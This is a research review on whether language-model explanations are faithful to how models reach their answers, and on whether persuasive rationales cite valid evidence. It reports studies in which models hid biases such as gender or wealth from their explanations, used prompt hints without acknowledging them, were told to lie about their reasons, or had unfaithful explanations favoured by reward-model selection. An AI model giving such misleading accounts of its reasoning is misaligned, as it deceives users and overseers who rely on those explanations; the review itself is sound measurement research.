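Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires evidence of how the model behaves, but not an answer key. People who rank explanations normally don't have that evidence.

### What readers cannot see

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that readers can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because they would have to compare it with the process that produced the answer, which they can't observe. If they already understood that process, they wouldn't need the explanation. For the same reason, people can't correctly label explanations as faithful or unfaithful for researchers. They can only judge whether an explanation is plausible, by comparing it with their own idea of how someone might sensibly reach the answer.

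Showing that an explanation improves people's decisions does not establish that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting random meaningful words in the input when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would spot errors and make better decisions because they would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

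Plausibility and faithfulness may still be linked. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, suggest that if a problem has one natural solution and the model is competent, the plausible explanation and the faithful one may be the same. But researchers can't tell from ratings how often that happens, so they have to test the model.

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can tell which steps in a model's written reasoning influenced later ones. The researchers showed 80 people with university degrees the reasoning that two models wrote while solving school arithmetic problems. For each of 50 sentences, participants picked which of four earlier sentences had influenced it. The researchers had determined the correct answers by deleting earlier sentences one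 at a time and having the model continue from the shortened text. Participants were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model writes "Each sprint is 60 meters." Deleting an earlier sentence that gave the distance made no difference, presumably because the question also gave it, but the model's next sentence did change after deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The test is demanding and measures effects on the next sentence rather than the final answer. Still, the participants' sense of which sentences followed from which was a poor guide to what the model had used.

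Elaraby and colleagues' raters had even less information, because they compared rationales from different models and saw no other output from either model. If a model tended to recommend whichever argument came first, the raters could not have discovered this from its rationale.

In Dementaviciute and colleagues' adaptation, the researchers assigned the choice, so the model had no decision of its own to report. The most faithful explanation for defending the argument would be that the instructions required it. The model might have chosen the same argument anyway, but that wouldn't affect its score.

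Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, show how misleading an explanation of an assigned answer can be. They asked a model yes-or-no questions and had it explain the answer it had rejected. People who used these explanations to predict its answers to related questions were right 38.2 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. With explanations of answers the model had chosen, they were right 83.4 per cent of the time. This is an extreme case, because the model had always preferred the right answer and was defending the wrong one.

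A judge that sees only the text can also reward unfaithful explanations. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) asked a small model to fill in missing pronouns without relying on stereotypes about professions. They measured the profession's influence by replacing it with a neutral word such as "person". When a reward model picked the best of 16 responses, the gap in stereotypical answers between the original and neutral sentences grew from 7.6 to 20.9 percentage points, while the share of explanations that acknowledged the profession rose only from 23.3 to 30.3 per cent.

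In their other task, the model had to solve mathematics problems without using a solution included in the prompt. The same selection did not make the model rely more on that solution, but its explanations hardly ever mentioned using it. Misleading explanations became less common when the researchers gave the reward model evidence of what had influenced the answer.

### Testing faithfulness by changing the input

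One way to obtain such evidence is to change something in the question and see whether the answer changes. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with different strengths. Over 100 trials, GPT-3.5 chose the woman 74 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped only the applicants' genders, the younger applicant, now a man, won 30 per cent of the time. If gender had played no part, he should still have won about 74 per cent. The model's explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

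To turn this into a score, Matton and colleagues first measure how much each concept affects the model's answers. If $p(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to the original question and $p'(y)$ its probability after the change, the effect is

$$\sum_y p'(y)\,\ln\frac{p'(y)}{p(y)}$$

which is zero if the change makes no difference. For the nursing example, it is 0.70 ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. If there are several ways to change a concept, the researchers average their effects. They then count how often the explanations present each concept as a reason. Faithfulness is the correlation, across concepts, between effect and frequency of mention.

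The table shows the results for another question. A rich man and a low-income man have both volunteered for a library bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven. The models had to say which man is "generally incompetent" or answer that this was undetermined.

| Concept | Effect on GPT-3.5 | Mentioned by GPT-3.5 | Effect on GPT-4o | Mentioned by GPT-4o |
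|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| How wealthy they were | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |
| Faithfulness | 0.72 | | −0.34 | |

GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help, even though his actions were just as ambiguous. So the mention of wealth had made it cautious, probably because of safety training. Its explanations left this out, yet a reader would have little reason to doubt them.

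The score is imprecise for a single question. GPT-4o's published score of −0.34 has a 90 per cent interval from −0.92 to 0.28. Its figures in the table give a simple correlation of −0.50, but the published score is less extreme because the researchers also used information from other questions. A score can also hide important differences. GPT-3.5 scored higher, but its explanations left out a bias. The model was more than twice as likely to choose the man who asked for help when he was described as rich.

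### Testing faithfulness by predicting the model

An explanation that reports the model's real reasons should help someone predict what the model will do next. Researchers call this property simulatability. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) used it to test 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Suppose a model's answer is that a 45-year-old man does not have heart disease, and an observer has to predict its answer for a 62-year-old man who is otherwise identical. If the model's explanation was that the first man is young, the observer should expect the answer to change. If the explanation mentioned only his normal blood pressure, the observer should expect the same answer. If the answer does change, the explanation about age would have been more useful for predicting it.

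Mayne and colleagues used five other language models as observers. Each made its predictions once with the explanation and once without it, though it always saw the model's original answer. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

$$\frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A$ is the observers' accuracy. If explanations raise accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the score is 30 per cent.

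On 7,000 pairs of related questions about health, business and ethics, every model's explanations raised accuracy on average. The gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points, which is 11.0 to 36.5 per cent of the possible improvement.

However, 5 to 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight, citing the principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

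The score was also much lower for moral dilemmas (6.0 per cent) than for diabetes diagnoses (42.8 per cent). Choosing the better of two arguments, like resolving a moral dilemma, has no answer key, so the average may be too high for the kind of rationale that Elaraby and colleagues ranked.

The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. These substitutes were nearly as useful, scoring 28 to 33 per cent compared with 30 to 36 per cent for the models' own explanations. Mayne and colleagues take the difference, 1.7 to 4.3 points, as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves. But about nine-tenths of the benefit did not depend on that knowledge. Different models probably give the same answer for similar reasons, so a sensible explanation from another model is often useful too.

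### Objections to the tests

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that tests that change the input are unsuited to language models. A model can answer the same question differently on different runs, and even a missing comma can change its answer. If researchers mask part of the input, the model may refuse to answer or rely on general knowledge. Inputs rewritten by a language model may contain hidden patterns that other models respond to.

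Matton and colleagues reduce the first problem by collecting 50 responses to each question. But they use GPT-4o to rewrite the questions, so an answer could change because of the new wording rather than the changed concept. A useful control would be to reword each question without changing any concept and measure how much the answers change.

The objections are weaker against Mayne and colleagues' study, which took its related questions from real datasets. The researchers also estimated how much randomness limited the scores. An observer who always knew the most likely answer would have scored 77.8 per cent for one model and 91.0 per cent for another, but the explanations scored about 35 per cent for each, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall. Herrewijnen and colleagues deliberately leave simulatability out of their discussion.

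Researchers still have no agreed way to check faithfulness tests. Sun points out that the tests rest on different assumptions and may measure different aspects of faithfulness, so their results can vary between tasks and models.

### Human judgments beside tests of faithfulness

Chen and colleagues came closest to comparing persuasiveness with faithfulness. For each question, they collected four explanations, two from GPT-3.5 and two from GPT-4. People rated how plausible each explanation was, meaning how factually correct and logically coherent. The researchers separately measured how accurately each explanation let someone predict the model's answers to related questions.

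In one example, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because most Moroccans are Muslim and pork is not commonly eaten there. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly was hard to find too, but GPT-4 said pork belly was not hard to find.

Across the four explanations for the same question, plausibility and predictive accuracy were almost unrelated (ρ = 0.02). Chen and colleagues conclude that noise can't explain this result, because the raters' plausibility scores correlated with one another at 0.38. But that figure covers only the noise in plausibility, not the noise in accuracy. To measure accuracy, they generated about ten related questions per explanation, of which only about six were usable. If an explanation's true accuracy is 80 per cent, six questions give a standard error of about 16 points, more than twice the typical gap between GPT-3.5 and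 GPT-4. The study could easily have missed a modest relationship.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, combined tests of faithfulness with physicians' ratings in a study of ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave the models 100 medical exam questions and sometimes added a hint that a wrong option was correct. With the hint, the models chose that option 74 to 85 per cent of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in 51 per cent of its explanations, and the other two almost never did.

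The researchers also deleted, one at a time, the parts of each question that the model had quoted in its reasoning. Only about 10 per cent of deletions changed the answer. The researchers infer that much of the reasoning was unfaithful, partly because deletions "improved predictions more often" than they harmed them. But that compares the share of wrong answers that deletions fixed with the share of correct answers they spoiled, and ChatGPT had only eight wrong answers. Overall, deletions spoiled more correct answers than they fixed wrong ones, which slightly lowered the accuracy of all three models.

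*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, a 2026 review, points out another problem with this test, which is that deleting one step cannot distinguish an unnecessary reason from a redundant one. If a fever and a high white cell count both point to infection, a model may use both and still give the same answer if either one is deleted.

Five physicians and ten laypeople rated the models' answers to 30 patients' questions from an online forum. The physicians rated ChatGPT highest on most measures, while the laypeople saw little difference between the models. ChatGPT almost never acknowledged using a hint, whereas Claude, which often did, got lower ratings from the physicians. This is only suggestive, because there were three models and the ratings and tests covered different questions, so no explanation has both a physician's rating and a test result.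 The paper also describes some of the physicians' ratings as measures of faithfulness, but they concerned logical consistency, medical accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm, which a physician can judge without knowing how the model reached its answer.

Aziz (2026), in *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, asked eight people to rate faithfulness directly. They judged 100 decisions about hate speech, each presented in four ways, for plausibility, faithfulness and trustworthiness. The sample was small, though it produced 9,600 ratings. Participants' ratings of faithfulness had almost no correlation with the study's measure of faithfulness (r below 0.03). Their trust in wrong decisions was also 96 to 98 per cent of their trust in right ones.

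Aziz concludes that participants could not tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, but the study judged faithfulness by the words that human annotators had marked as reasons for their own decisions. Those words show why people might call a post hateful, while the software may have relied on something else. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg warn against using human answers as the standard. The thesis therefore shows only that participants' ratings did not match the annotators' reasons.

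In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) found that people judged explanations differently when they could compare them. The researchers asked 99 people to imagine being reporters choosing headlines with an AI assistant, and told the model to lie about its reasons in some of its explanations. When participants rated responses one at a time, average trust was close to 4 out of 5 and did not differ significantly between types of explanation. When they ranked responses side by side, they placed the deliberately false explanations below ordinary ones.

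The researchers assumed, without testing, that the ordinary explanations were faithful. Participants may have ranked the false ones lower because they made less sense, not because they misreported the model's reasons. If so, a pairwise ranking can penalise crude inventions that readers would accept in normal use, when they usually see only one explanation. It would not penalise a false explanation that makes good sense.

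### Length as a shared cause

Longer rationales tend to rank as more persuasive, and length can also improve scores on tests of faithfulness. Siegel and colleagues examined this with 62 models. They inserted a random word into a question, then checked whether the model's answer changed and whether its explanation mentioned the word. An earlier version of the test counted only influential words that the explanation left out, so a model could get a perfect score by copying the whole question into its explanation.

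Suppose researchers insert 100 words, one at a time, and ten of them change the answer.

| | Short explanations | Long explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Influential words mentioned | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Other words mentioned | 9 of 90 | 45 of 90 |
| Score on the earlier test | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Correlation between influence and mention | 0.27 | 0.18 |

The long explanations do twice as well on the earlier test because they mention more words overall. They have a lower correlation, the measure Siegel and colleagues prefer, because they also mention many words that made no difference.

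In the real experiments, length seemed to explain much of the difference between models trained to follow instructions and models that imitated human explanations. Longer explanations generally mentioned more influential words and more irrelevant ones. A study comparing persuasiveness with scores on the earlier test could therefore find a positive relationship simply because long explanations do well on both. Using the correlation reduces this problem, but researchers would still need to compare explanations of similar length.

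A model's ability may also affect both the persuasiveness and the faithfulness of its explanations. Siegel and colleagues found that larger models gave more faithful explanations, although Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among the leading commercial models. More capable models also tend to write more persuasive rationales, so persuasiveness and faithfulness could be correlated across models even if each model's more persuasive explanations were no more faithful than its others.

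### A study that would compare the two directly

No published study appears to have ranked the same explanations by both persuasiveness and tested faithfulness. A good design would compare several explanations of one decision by one model. The model would choose freely between two arguments, then explain its choice eight times under different instructions, such as to be brief, detailed, convincing or simply accurate. The explanations would have to come after the choice, because writing out reasons beforehand can change it. The causes of the choice would then be the same for all eight explanations, so any difference in faithfulness would come from the texts.

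To find out which features affected the model's choice, researchers would swap the order of the arguments, change their length, or remove an appeal to individual rights, and run each version many times. They could then check which explanations named those features.

They would also ask observers to use each explanation to predict the model's choices between other arguments. If the explanation was that the model preferred an argument against compulsory flu vaccination because it rested on a clear ethical principle, an observer would expect the model to prefer principled arguments about gambling too. With 50 predictions per explanation, an accuracy of 80 per cent would have a standard error below 6 percentage points.

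One group of people would rank the eight explanations by comparing them in pairs, as in the 2024 study. Each person in another group would see only one explanation, since Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that this could change the outcome. For each decision, researchers would calculate the correlation between persuasiveness and faithfulness among explanations of similar length, then average the correlations over many decisions.

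The same data would show whether asking for a convincing explanation, as Elaraby and colleagues did, makes it less faithful.

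## Persuasiveness and the validity of cited evidence

An explanation can report a model's real reasons and still rest on bad evidence. Anyone with access to the sources can check the evidence without an answer key or experiments on the model, though this takes more work than judging which of two texts is more convincing.

### Three checks on one rationale

For the evidence in an explanation to be valid, it has to pass three checks:

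- The evidence exists, and the explanation describes it correctly.
- The evidence supports the claim it accompanies.
- The explanation does not leave out important evidence on the other side.

A rationale about self-driving cars in Elaraby and colleagues' appendix has problems with all three. The topic is "We should promote autonomous cars", and both arguments are in favour. The first is that research into these cars will lead to breakthroughs in sensors and machine vision that are useful in other fields. The second is that autonomous vehicles, especially trucks, will be safer. The second argument also includes the claims that trucking is not America's most common job and that relatively few people will lose their jobs, and a link to a 2015 news article.

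Llama2-7B-chat chose the first argument. Its original one-sentence rationale contrasted benefits across many fields with a narrow focus on safety. When the researchers asked for two sentences in favour of the choice and two against the alternative, the model wrote a longer text. It first conceded that the second argument "mentions potential job losses in the trucking industry", but said the benefits "far outweigh these potential drawbacks". It then repeated the point about breakthroughs, added that autonomous vehicles will be safer, "including trucks", and concluded that the first argument is more compelling.

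The new rationale misdescribes the rejected argument, which is the evidence to check first. That argument, the second, mentions jobs to say that few people will lose them, but someone who read only the rationale would think it warned of job losses. The original rationale left out the point about jobs, which is a smaller fault than reversing it.

The claim about safety fails the second check. Safety is a reason to promote autonomous cars, but not a reason to prefer the first argument, which doesn't mention it. The rationale supports the first argument with the main point of the rejected one.

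The link in the second argument has a similar weakness. Judging by its headline, the article supports the claim that truck driving is not the most common job. But an occupation can employ millions of people without being the most common, so this does not show that few drivers would lose their jobs.

The rationale is one-sided because it doesn't mention that the second argument cites a source, or that the first gives no evidence for its claim that breakthroughs will "invariably" follow.

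This is a single example from a small, obsolete model. Elaraby and colleagues did not check the evidence in any of the rationales, since their test of "validity" covered only grammar and coherence. They also don't report how this rationale ranked, only that the new ones ranked higher on average. GPT-4, which did the ranking, had both arguments and could have noticed the misdescription, but its instructions were to decide which rationale was more persuasive. Comparing all the old and new rationales with the arguments they describe could show whether asking for persuasion makes such mistakes more common.

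### Citations and readers' preferences

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) applied the second check on a larger scale in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. They tested four early search tools, which answer questions and cite web pages, on 1,450 queries each. Human raters scored how useful each answer seemed, from 1 to 5, and then checked its citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of sentences fully supported by their citations.

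| Search tool | Perceived usefulness | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% |
| perplexity.ai | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% |
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% |

The tool with the least accurate citations seemed the most useful, and the one with the most accurate citations seemed the least useful. The correlation between usefulness and citation precision was −0.96, but it is based on only four tools, whose usefulness scores differed by less than 0.3 points.

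The raters did not necessarily dislike accuracy. Liu and colleagues suggest that Bing Chat had high precision because it often copied from its sources, even when they didn't answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution. Its citations supported these statements, which were of little use to the person asking.

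These measures also miss much of what makes cited evidence valid. A citation can support a false claim if the source is wrong, as Liu and colleagues point out. An answer could score 100 per cent on both measures while citing sources from only one side of a dispute.

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, looked directly at whether people prefer answers with sound citations. On their website, users asked a question, saw answers from two unnamed search tools, and could vote for the one they preferred. The researchers collected over 12,000 votes. They then added features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry model:

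$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = \theta_A - \theta_B + \beta x$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the logarithms of the two tools' strengths, and $x$ is the standardised difference between the answers in some feature, such as the number of citations. If $\beta$ is positive, the answer with more of that feature tends to win.

Answers with more citations were more likely to win, with a coefficient of 0.21 for the number of citations. To find out whether the citations' accuracy mattered, the researchers had a language model compare each claim in about 800 conversations with the page it cited. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Between two equally strong tools, a one-unit advantage in either kind therefore gives an answer about a 57 per cent chance of winning. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant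 effect.

Miroyan and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of citations may influence users. This is reasonable, but the data are correlational. Users also preferred longer answers (0.33), which have room for more citations of every kind, and the researchers don't report adjusting the comparison of supporting and irrelevant citations for length. Some citations labeled "irrelevant" may also have been partly relevant, because the model had only three labels to choose from, and some of these citations were to loosely related pages or pages from which the answer had drawn an inference.

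Some of the users' other preferences look sensible. For example, they tended to vote against answers that cited Wikipedia, which seems reasonable because the researchers found that its articles were often too broad for the question or too old for questions about current events.

Results from scientific questions are more encouraging. *SciArena* (2025) reports votes on answers about scientific literature. The coefficient was 0.155 for supporting citations and negative for irrelevant ones, while the number of citations mattered little (0.039). These users apparently distinguished supporting citations from irrelevant ones. They may have known the literature or had more reason to check, but comparing the two websites can't show which.

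*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) examines the SciArena votes in more detail. People preferred answers with more varied citations but fewer citations overall. The effect of variety was small. An increase of one standard deviation raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points.

It can be reasonable to reward the number of citations in some tasks. In *OmniScientist* (2025), literature reviews with more citations consistently received higher preference scores, which the researchers call a "visual bias". But in their example, the losing review had only five citations, which they consider far too few. They also found that a review could compete by interpreting its sources in more depth.

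These votes measure which answer people preferred, which isn't quite the same as which one persuaded them. An experiment could measure both by keeping the wording of an answer fixed and changing only its links. Some readers would see links to pages that support the claims, others links to irrelevant pages, and the rest no links. If both kinds of link raised belief equally, the presence of citations would explain the increase. The researchers could also record who opened the links, since a reader who never opens one has little chance of telling a good citation from a bad one.

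### Evidence on the other side

One-sidedness is harder to measure, because it requires deciding what the explanation should have mentioned. Ajwani and colleagues used a language model to decide this in their study of explanations of assigned answers, while Patil (2025) used simple word-based classifiers in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*.

The model DeepSeek-R1 categorised film reviews, news items and short descriptions of things such as albums and companies, and explained each choice. Patil trained the classifiers on the same kinds of text, so that each word had a weight for or against each category. In a film review, "wonderful" might count towards "positive" and "dull" against it. For every text, Patil took up to five of the strongest words on each side and calculated what share of them DeepSeek's explanation mentioned.

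| Texts | DeepSeek's answer | Supporting words mentioned | Contradicting words mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Correct | 27.7% | 13.0% |
| Film reviews | Wrong | 21.2% | 19.8% |
| News items | Correct | 53.4% | 15.4% |
| News items | Wrong | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| Short descriptions | Correct | 51.5% | 12.0% |
| Short descriptions | Wrong | 30.2% | 21.1% |

Explanations of wrong answers mentioned more contradicting words for all three kinds of text. But the paper is inconsistent about what these words contradict. In some places it is the category DeepSeek chose, and in others it is the category the classifier chose or the correct one. It is therefore unclear whether readers could take contrary evidence in an explanation as a warning.

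Suppose a news item about a football club's debts belongs under "business", but DeepSeek classifies it as "sports" and cites the words "team" and "season". Those words count against the correct category but support DeepSeek's answer, so an explanation that mentions them is still one-sided.

Patil's detailed description of the method and a follow-up test on the news items both point to the classifier's category. Deleting contradicting words, instead of random ones, corrected 270 of DeepSeek's errors and caused 98 new ones. If the words had been evidence against DeepSeek's wrong answers, deleting them should have made it more likely to keep those answers. The explanations of wrong answers therefore probably cited the words that had misled the model. Such an explanation could pass the first check, because the words were in the text, and fail the third.

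A classifier of this kind can show which words usually go with a category, but not which words DeepSeek relied on. It also can't show whether those words were good evidence in context, since it would give "wonderful" much the same weight in "far from wonderful" as elsewhere. Patil didn't ask readers how persuasive the explanations were, so the study doesn't show whether mentioning contrary evidence makes an explanation less convincing.

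### Winning a debate and impressing a crowd

The debate study, *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, compares persuasiveness with "logical persuasiveness", which it defines by who wins under formal rules. A debater loses by accepting the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own. If neither happens within 40 turns, or within 30 minutes when a person is taking part, the debate is a draw. Unlike the logical quality that judges rated in Ocampo and colleagues' study, this measure depends on how the opponent responds.

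The logical ranking and the crowd's ranking agreed moderately (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.41). They placed a given pair of debaters in the same order about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for unrelated rankings. So the crowd's opinion carried some information about who won, but not much. The crowd placed the top debater under the rules, a student, 15th out of 22.

Each of the three language models debated in a basic version and an enhanced version. The enhanced version divided the work among several specialised agents and could look up arguments in a database. In the table, 1 is the best rank.

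| Model | Crowd's ranking, basic → enhanced | Logical ranking, basic → enhanced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 → 1 | 4 → 13 |
| Grok 3 | 9 → 2 | 12 → 14 |
| Mistral Medium | 8 → 6 | 2 → 5 |

With the enhancements, every model did better with the crowd but worse under the rules. The additional material may have made the debaters sound better informed without making their positions easier to defend. However, the researchers did not test whether any of these differences were statistically significant.

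The logical ranking also has weaknesses. Each model judged whether it had conceded, so a model that never conceded could avoid losing however badly it argued. The crowd read excerpts of only four turns, while the rules applied to whole debates, and every debate was on the same political topic. Evidence did not have to be true, so a debater could win with an invented statistic if the opponent did not challenge it.

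### Legal content and rhetorical form

Sound evidence sometimes does persuade more. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, logically valid reasons for believing false headlines were more persuasive than invalid ones, although the reasons were deceptive. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* reports a more direct attempt to separate substance from style. Four models acted as advocates in 15 real appeal cases on which the human judges had disagreed. Twenty model judges, some of them versions of the advocate models, then read an argument for each side and decided who should win.

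To test the effect of legal content, the researchers had a model argue against itself. One version received only the facts and the legal question, while the other also received a summary of the arguments from the real case. Because the same model wrote both sides, any consistent advantage for the second version would probably come from having better points. The table shows how often the second version won.

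| Judge | GPT-4o as advocate | GPT-5.1 as advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 68.0% | 59.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60.4% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.8% | 54.4% |

The version with the real arguments won more often in all eight comparisons, though only the 68.0 per cent result was statistically significant on its own. The researchers calculate that eight wins out of eight would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.004), but this overstates the evidence somewhat because the comparisons all involve the same 15 cases and so are not independent. The larger gains for GPT-4o, the weaker advocate, do fit the idea that content matters, since a weaker advocate is more likely to miss good points without help.

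By comparison, when the strongest and weakest advocates met in the main experiment, the stronger one won between 63 and 91 per cent of the time, depending on the judge. The rest of that advantage should not be attributed to rhetoric, because a strong advocate may find better legal points from the facts alone, and the summary adds little for an advocate that has already found them. The researchers conclude that content plays some role but can't say how much it matters relative to form.

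They also compared American and Irish cases, assuming that models know more American law than Irish law. In 34 of 40 comparisons, the advocate's quality affected the verdict more in the American cases. This could mean that judges recognise a good legal point more easily when they know the law. But there were only five cases from each country, and these could have differed in other ways.

Two law graduates chose which argument in each of 180 pairs was more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs (kappa = 0.12). Both preferred GPT-5.1's arguments overall, as the model judges did. The model judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last. The model judges may have been responding to something that lawyers don't value, but the graduates' low agreement makes their judgments weak evidence for this.

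With 14 of the 20 judges, arguments that opened with a precedent tended to do better than those that opened with the wording of the law. The researchers suspect this is because a strong case is more likely to have a precedent behind it. They don't report checking whether the precedents were real or whether the advocates described them correctly, so the results can't show whether an invented precedent would have worked as well.
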